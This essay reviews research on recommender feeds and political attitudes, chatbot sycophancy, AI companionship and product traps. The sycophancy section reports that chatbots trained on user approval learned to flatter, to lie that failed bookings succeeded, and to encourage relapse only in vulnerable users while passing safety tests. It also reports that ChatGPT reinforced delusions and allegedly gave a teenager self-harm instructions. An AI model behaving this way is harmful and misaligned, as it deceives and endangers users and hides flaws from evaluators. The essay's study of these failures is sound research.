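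Switching to the ranked feed moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined measure of all the questions about policy and current events. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who switched would be more conservative than a randomly chosen person who did not about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the feed had no effect. The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

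The content of the feeds fits this result. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Posts by news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the ranked one, while posts by political activists made up 22% of the chronological feed and 27% of the ranked one. The share of conservative posts was 14.6% in the chronological feed and 17.1% in the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts differed less, at 32% and 33%.

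X may not have intended to move users towards conservative positions. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the algorithm promotes whatever people react to, which on X in 2023 happened to be more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues mention earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company, but they also say that the effects may depend on the owner's preferences. If Quattrociocchi is right, the shift was an unintended consequence of ranking by engagement. An engineer who assumed that such ranking would be politically neutral would have been mistaken.

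### Why switching it off may not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Suppose someone follows 50 accounts, and the ranked feed introduces them to ten activists, whom they also follow. If they return to the chronological feed, X stops recommending new activists, but they still see posts from those ten.

People who switched the algorithm on became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

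This could also explain the results on Facebook and Instagram. By 2020, users there had spent years with ranked feeds, which may already have influenced which Pages they followed and which groups they joined. Three months without ranking would not have reversed those choices.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinion. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so a gap of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. The researchers also never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same person, which would have been the most direct test of whether the effect lasts.

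The contrast may also reflect differences between the people in the two groups. X shows the ranked feed by default, so the quarter of participants who began on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences changed the results little, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the contrast.

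The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that party loyalty didn't change because political identities shift less easily than opinions on current issues and may take far longer than seven weeks to do so.

### Changing how much hostility people see

A chronological feed differs from a ranked one in many ways. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) isolated one of them, exposure to antidemocratic attitudes, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

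The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted a user's ranked feed on X and sent it to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

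In July and August 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used the extension for ten days, with no changes to their feeds for the first three. In one experiment, the extension then pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a comparison group with an unchanged feed.

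After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the experiments support each other because they moved feelings in opposite directions, as the third premise predicts. 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few were likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

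In surveys within the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more when they saw more. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the change in feelings about the other party to about three years of the long-term rise in polarisation in the United States, but the study ended after a week, so it cannot show whether the change lasts.

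*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment that found a smaller effect. Over six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 Americans used an extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers tested five alternatives to the platforms' own ranking, most of them designed to promote constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

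The effect was 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combined these ratings with willingness to be friends with people from the other party. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, a person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a person without one about 50.8% of the time. The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, so one could pass the usual statistical test by luck. However, all five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction. Two had a significant effect individually. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added articles from reliable news organisations.

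The altered feeds had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy between the parties, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. A company might be able to reduce hostility a little without losing much business. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so changing every feed might have a larger effect.

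### How the results fit together

The main experiments on attitudes changed different things:

| Study | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off, X | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on, X | 7 weeks | More conservative on some issues; no change in polarisation |
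| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts, X | 1 week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, three platforms | 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

Replacing the whole algorithm can have effects that cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy content. Removing only hostile posts avoids these offsetting changes, so it could reduce polarisation even if a chronological feed would not.

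X's algorithm also changed the balance between left and right, and it shifted opinions on issues in the same direction. This is evidence of political influence, but it doesn't support the popular claim that feeds make each side hate the other more.

The studies also differed in how much political content participants saw. About a third of the posts that Piccardi's participants saw on X were about politics or social issues, partly because the researchers excluded people who saw very few such posts. The Facebook figure of 3.9% covers only links to political news, so the two are not directly comparable, but a typical Facebook user probably had much less political content for an algorithm to rearrange. Finally, an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found would be easy to miss in a less sensitive study, so failing to detect an effect does not show that there was none.

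The third premise therefore holds in a limited form, since what a feed shows can change political attitudes by small amounts. It is much less certain how much of today's polarisation comes from ordinary engagement ranking. The reranking experiments measured the effect of hostile posts, but their results cannot be used to calculate that share. Removing nine-tenths of such posts and adding a quarter more had effects of similar size, so dislike does not change in simple proportion to exposure.

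All five experiments, counting the Bluesky trial, took place in the United States, four of them during a presidential campaign. They changed participants' feeds while everyone else's stayed the same, so they could not measure effects on society as a whole, such as politicians becoming more aggressive because they think aggressive posts rank higher.

They also did not observe people who had never used a ranked feed. Even the X users who began the study on the chronological setting had at some point switched away from the default ranked feed. Giving new users a chronological feed from their first day and surveying them for several years would come closer to measuring the full effect, though many of the posts they read would still be written by people trying to do well in the ranked feed.

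## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A feed can only select from posts that people have already written, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so training it on people's reactions changes what it writes. Because most people enjoy agreement, this training can produce sycophancy even if no engineer wants it. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

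### How ratings become a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its chatbot, ChatGPT. Engineers start with a language model, a program that has learned to predict text, and train it on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the system scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

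Some scores come from comparisons. A paid rater reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second program, called a reward model, learns to score any reply. A common formula links the scores to the choices:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose raters pick a flattering reply over a candid one 60% of the time. The flattering reply then scores about 0.41 higher. Engineers usually also limit how much training can change the model by penalizing drift from the starting version. If the model originally wrote both kinds of reply equally often, the odds of a flattering reply after full training are 1.5 to the power of 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty.

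| Weight of the penalty (β) | Odds of flattery | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |

With a light penalty, a modest majority among raters turns into almost constant flattery, although two raters in five preferred candour.

Companies can also train chatbots on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give replies. This feedback costs nothing to collect, and it comes from the people the product is for. But a team that treats a thumbs-up as proof that a reply helped is relying on revealed preference, as the designers of feeds do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list several ways such feedback can mislead. Users may reward a reply for supporting their biases, or rate it before its bad effects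 appear. They also can't see everything the chatbot did. And because users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, a model can learn to treat different people differently, which it can't do with a paid rater it knows nothing about.

Human feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Williams and colleagues note that earlier research found sycophancy in language models but did not establish how much of it came from reinforcement learning and how much came from their training text.

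### An experiment with simulated users

Five months before OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind, Williams and colleagues tested how training on user feedback might change a chatbot's behavior. They had a small language model from Meta, which already had safety training, talk to simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies as those users would. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the ratings and repeated the cycle several times.

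In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for doing so.

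Few real users would reward a therapist for inappropriate encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rating it highly. They also included hints about personality in each user's background. The chatbot learned to give this encouragement to the vulnerable 2% and appropriate advice to everyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

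Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training material, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking experiment it replaced the lies with subtler attempts to discourage users from taking their trips.

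The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. They used simulated people, and their models were small by today's standards. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI launched an update to the model on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the update's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI published a more detailed explanation on 2 May.

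The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. According to the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The main signal scores a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.64 to 0.56. If its weight falls to 60% and the scores stay the same, the flattering reply wins by 0.62 to 0.58, even though the main signal still scores the candid reply higher.

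Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but according to OpenAI they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's published rules for the model discouraged it.

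OpenAI weighed its users' positive reactions against its testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call." Its A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The company had trained the model partly on approval and then checked the result partly by measuring approval, so the A/B tests couldn't reveal that approval was the wrong thing to measure.

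By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the new version of the model was not behaving as expected. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about a day.

### What employees said later

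Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate updates to a handful, and that one, known internally as HH, did best in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company.

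The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told colleagues that HH was too eager to continue conversations and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged the problem, unless the discussion took place outside the formal review. The risk was not new. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was still developing its own.

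The withdrawal was also less complete than it seemed. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

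OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the company's attention to return visits, saying they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But people may also return to a chatbot because it praises them.

### When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. GPT-5 validated users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Some users complained that it was cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

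The quick reversal suggests that the company had not expected such a strong reaction, though it had some reason to. In 2020, its staff had studied Replika, an app that offered AI friends and used OpenAI's technology. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) also describes research on users who reported intense feelings of loss when Replika changed or ended these relationships.

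Replacing the model with a less flattering one was probably safer for many people, but it unintentionally hurt some of those who had become attached to the old one. Their complaints were good evidence of how attached they were, but not of whether the attachment had been good for them.

The reaction also affected the company's plans. By mid-October, Altman was saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Users could choose its personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". That month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

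### Flattering advice about quarrels

People act on chatbots' advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Across three sets of questions, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set came from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47%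 of a set of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model whose replies either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. On a seven-point scale, people who received endorsing replies rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined being in a dispute. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those who had received endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

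People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% better and said they were 13% more likely to return to the model for similar advice. Telling them that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence. A company could therefore improve its ratings and get more return visits while making its users worse at settling arguments.

These experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so it is hard to tell whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering model with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one of its studies, which had 1,099 participants, people who had a single conversation about a conflict with the flattering model were no more likely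 to blame the other person, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective, than those who talked to the neutral model. The two teams measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that criticism accounts for part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. Most discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging model, and the rest used no AI. At the end, people with the flattering model were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The researchers had labelled satisfaction an exploratory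 measure in advance, so the satisfaction result needs repeating.

In another of their studies, 500 people tried all three kinds of model without labels and chose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

### Loneliness and attachment

In a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort in the previous twelve months, and 4% did so daily (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Most of them used general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

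OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran one of the first long trials of how chatbot use affects people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

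Participants ended the trial slightly less lonely than they began it, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so something other than the chatbot, such as the season, could have caused both changes. At a given level of use, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, but these advantages shrank or disappeared with heavier use.

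People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. This is the trial's best-known result, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused these problems, because participants weren't randomly assigned an amount of use and chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or they may have turned to the chatbot more as they became lonelier. Average use was about five minutes a day, far less than in the worst cases journalists have described.

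Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. A company that steered people away from personal subjects to prevent dependence might therefore be acting on another mistaken assumption about its users.

Kirk and colleagues isolated the effect of warmth by adjusting the inner workings of a language model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. They assigned the British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks, while a separate group had only one conversation. After the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

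Attachment lasted longer than enjoyment. People with friendly versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The researchers describe this pattern as continuing to want something while liking it less. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve people's mental or social well-being. Moderately friendly versions produced more enjoyment and attachment than the friendliest ones, so a company that tested different levels of warmth would have a reason to choose the level that creates the most attachment.

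### Evidence that companions help

Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, at least in the short term, and one that suggests they can help prevent suicide. Someone awake and alone at three in the morning may have no one else to talk to.

Users can also benefit from a chatbot while depending on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a study that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more problematic habits of use. A survey that measured only loneliness or only dependence would miss either the harm or the benefit to these users.

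AI companions may be less habit-forming than critics fear. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were the stronger habit. The paper also describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye, such as making them feel guilty. These tactics kept people talking longer, so the risk of dependence may vary greatly with how companies design their apps.

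Long-term evidence is less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Continued companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users interacted less with other people. But the researchers did not randomly assign users to have AI companions, and they could only partly correct for losing almost two-thirds of the sample.

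### Delusions and suicide

Experiments on loneliness exclude the most serious harms, because no researcher could ethically try to cause them. Evidence of those harms comes from company statistics, journalists, clinicians and lawsuits.

After launching GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The first figure doesn't show how many people became ill because of ChatGPT, since any group of 800 million includes many people with psychosis. It also comes from a period when the default model was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so the proportion may have been different with that model.

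Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The chatbot told one man that he was living in a simulation and another that he had discovered a mathematical formula that would break the internet. In some of these cases the messages show the chatbot reinforcing a false belief, but they can't show whether the person would have become delusional anyway. The count includes only cases that the reporters found, so it doesn't show how common such crises are among users.

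Mental health professionals told the same reporters that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Clinicians can describe how a patient's beliefs developed alongside conversations with a chatbot, but researchers would have to follow users and similar non-users over time to establish how often chatbots cause psychosis.

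Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. According to the lawsuit his parents filed in August, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which is stronger evidence of a fault than an accusation. In November, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and another legal group announced seven more lawsuits, some over deaths, and accused OpenAI of rushing out GPT-4o without proper testing.

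State governments followed. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) alleged that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under consumer protection laws. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported a suit by Texas later that month.

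Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) summarises the October complaints. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others. They want courts to order changes to the product and award penalties and damages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight states coordinated their suits, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. The complaints therefore shouldn't count as eight independent investigations.

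OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also says teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. That is reassuring about typical teenagers, but a small number could still be talking to it for hours.

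The states claim that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to be agreeable, but the company's own accounts describe the April flattery as unintended. Consumer protection cases depend largely on whether a company misled its customers, so a court could rule against OpenAI without deciding what caused any particular death.

### Testing for sycophancy before release

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates before everyone else.

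GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in outside tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found in October 2025 that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations, though OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations. The MIT laboratory that had worked on the 28-day trial also found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises significantly better, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

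Models across the industry generally became warmer up to 2025. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that their tendency to seek a relationship with the user rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Warmth is not the same as sycophancy, however, and companies have since replaced most of these models and most of those that Cheng and colleagues tested. Neither study therefore shows how sycophantic the models of late 2026 are.

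A sycophancy score also depends on how sycophancy is defined. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that researchers have variously measured whether a model accepts factual errors, endorses users' behaviour, supports their political views or fails to question their assumptions. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply flatters the user while contradicting them, so a test for agreement with users' statements would miss it.

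The length of a test also matters. Most of the extra appeal of Kirk's friendly models disappeared within 20 sessions, so a company that surveyed users after one conversation would have greatly overestimated how much those users would like the models a month later.

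## When everyone uses the same tool

Some effects of an AI system depend on how many people use it. A job applicant who uses a chatbot to write a cover letter has an advantage if few others do. When most applicants do, employers learn little from cover letters, and people who still write their own lose out too. Economists call the effect of one person's action on others an externality.

These cases share the mistaken assumption that a tool which benefits each person who chooses it must also benefit a group in which everyone chooses it. Asking individual users about their experience won't expose the mistake, nor will an A/B test that gives the tool to only a few of them.

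### Apps that their own users wish away

People may use an app more than they want to because of weak self-control, but even someone with perfect self-control can be worse off because the app exists. The usual way to value a free app is to ask people how much money they would accept to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, object that this compares having the app with going without it while everyone else has it. To find out whether the app benefits people, one has to compare life with it to life in which nobody has it.

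Suppose a student would be $10 worse off in a world where everyone uses TikTok than in a world without it, and $60 worse off if they were the only person not using it. The student would want $50 to leave TikTok, but would pay $10 to make it disappear. The researchers call this a product market trap.

In summer 2023 they looked for such traps among American college students. Their main sample included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, who answered three questions about a four-week break from the app:

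1. How much money would you want to deactivate your account while everyone else stayed?
2. How much would you want if we had also offered the other participating students at your university money to leave?
3. Would you rather that all participating students, including you, left or stayed, and how much is that worth to you?

The researchers designed the payments to reward honest answers. For the first question, a computer would make a randomly chosen student an offer. If the offer exceeded the student's minimum, the student would receive the full amount, so exaggerating the minimum couldn't raise the payment and could make the student miss a good offer. For the third question, one student would decide for the whole group, and the researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for leaving.

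| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if others had offers to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who preferred everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

By the paper's formula, an average user is $79 worse off as the only student without TikTok than if nobody had it (the $55 plus the $24). Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $65 on average for the others to leave, more than users would have. But opinions varied widely, and the median Instagram user still wanted to be paid about $10 to accept everyone leaving.

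The researchers asked Instagram and TikTok users who preferred a world without the app why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of the Instagram group and 40% of the TikTok group. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction.

### How far to trust the figures

Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who love an app are less likely to volunteer to give it up. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who took part would have preferred a world without it, compared with 39% of those who declined. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is still a large share.

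The mass deactivation never happened. Bursztyn and colleagues had told students that it would go ahead at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students, but the survey company's panel covered only about 7% of undergraduates at the universities in the sample. The researchers acknowledge that their wording came close to deception. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching the target at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the app more highly. Even so, the answers show what students expected of a campus without the app, and they might have felt differently after living on one for a month.

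TikTok looks like the worse trap when users are asked about everyone taking a month off, but Instagram does when they are asked about a world without the app. Most TikTok users wanted everyone to take a month off, but only a third wanted TikTok gone from the world.

To check whether some students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits, the researchers asked another group the same questions about navigation apps. These students also valued the apps less when asked about everyone losing them, but the value remained clearly positive, so they weren't hostile to every popular app.

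A trap of this kind would be hard to escape by agreement. TikTok users wanted $39 to leave even if others had offers to leave too, so many would be tempted to stay while their friends left. The researchers compare this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, says their findings particularly strengthen the case for regulating features that make it unpleasant not to use a product. Their paper gives the example of the green bubble that marks messages from other phones on an iPhone.

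The experiment measured the value of whole platforms, so it doesn't show how much their recommender systems contribute to the trap. If students stay mainly because their friends are there, a chronological feed might trap them too.

### Letters that stop telling applicants apart

Employers have long treated a carefully written application as evidence of more than the facts in it. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how this can work. A signal is informative if it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it is supposed to show.

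Suppose an interview is worth two hours of an applicant's time. A strong candidate needs one hour to tailor a letter to the job, because they understand what the job involves, while a weak candidate needs three. If the employer interviews everyone who sends a tailored letter, only strong candidates will write one. With 20 strong candidates and 80 weak ones, the employer receives tailored letters from the 20 strong candidates and interviews only them.

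Now suppose AI cuts the time to six minutes, or 0.1 hours, for everyone. All 100 candidates send a tailored letter, and the employer, who still has time for only 20 interviews, has to choose at random.

| | Strong candidate | Weak candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from writing, before AI | 2 − 1 = 1 hour | 2 − 3 = −1 hour, so does not write |
| Gain from writing, with AI | 2 × ⅕ − 0.1 = 0.3 hours | 2 × ⅕ − 0.1 = 0.3 hours |
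| Expected number interviewed, before AI | 20 | 0 |
| Expected number interviewed, with AI | 4 | 16 |

Strong candidates save 54 minutes on each letter but are still worse off. Refusing to use AI wouldn't help them, because they would spend an hour on the letter and have the same one-in-five chance. No single weak candidate does noticeable damage either. If only one had used AI, 20 of the 21 letters would still have come from strong candidates.

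Two studies have tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, compared about 33,000 coding jobs from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with about 28,000 from after it. They used a language model to score how well each application responded to the job post, and marked down letters a worker had copied from an earlier application.

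Before ChatGPT, raising a letter's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. By spring 2024, the same improvement was worth a cut of $15 or less. High scores had also predicted which workers would finish the job successfully if hired, but they no longer did. Workers had spent an average of only about a minute and a half reading the post and writing the old letters, but that small effort had been enough to make the letters informative.

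Employers also had more applications to read. The average per job rose from 29 to 63, and the success rate per application fell by more than half.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool that Freelancer.com gave to some of its paying members in April 2023. The tool writes a tailored cover letter, and employers cannot see who has used it. Access to the tool made letters more tailored, but the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool. OpenAI had released a more capable model, GPT-4, a month earlier, so the site's own tool may not have caused the whole decline.

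Employers responded by relying more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site. The correlation between these scores and replies rose by 22%. Past work is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers to the site have none to show.

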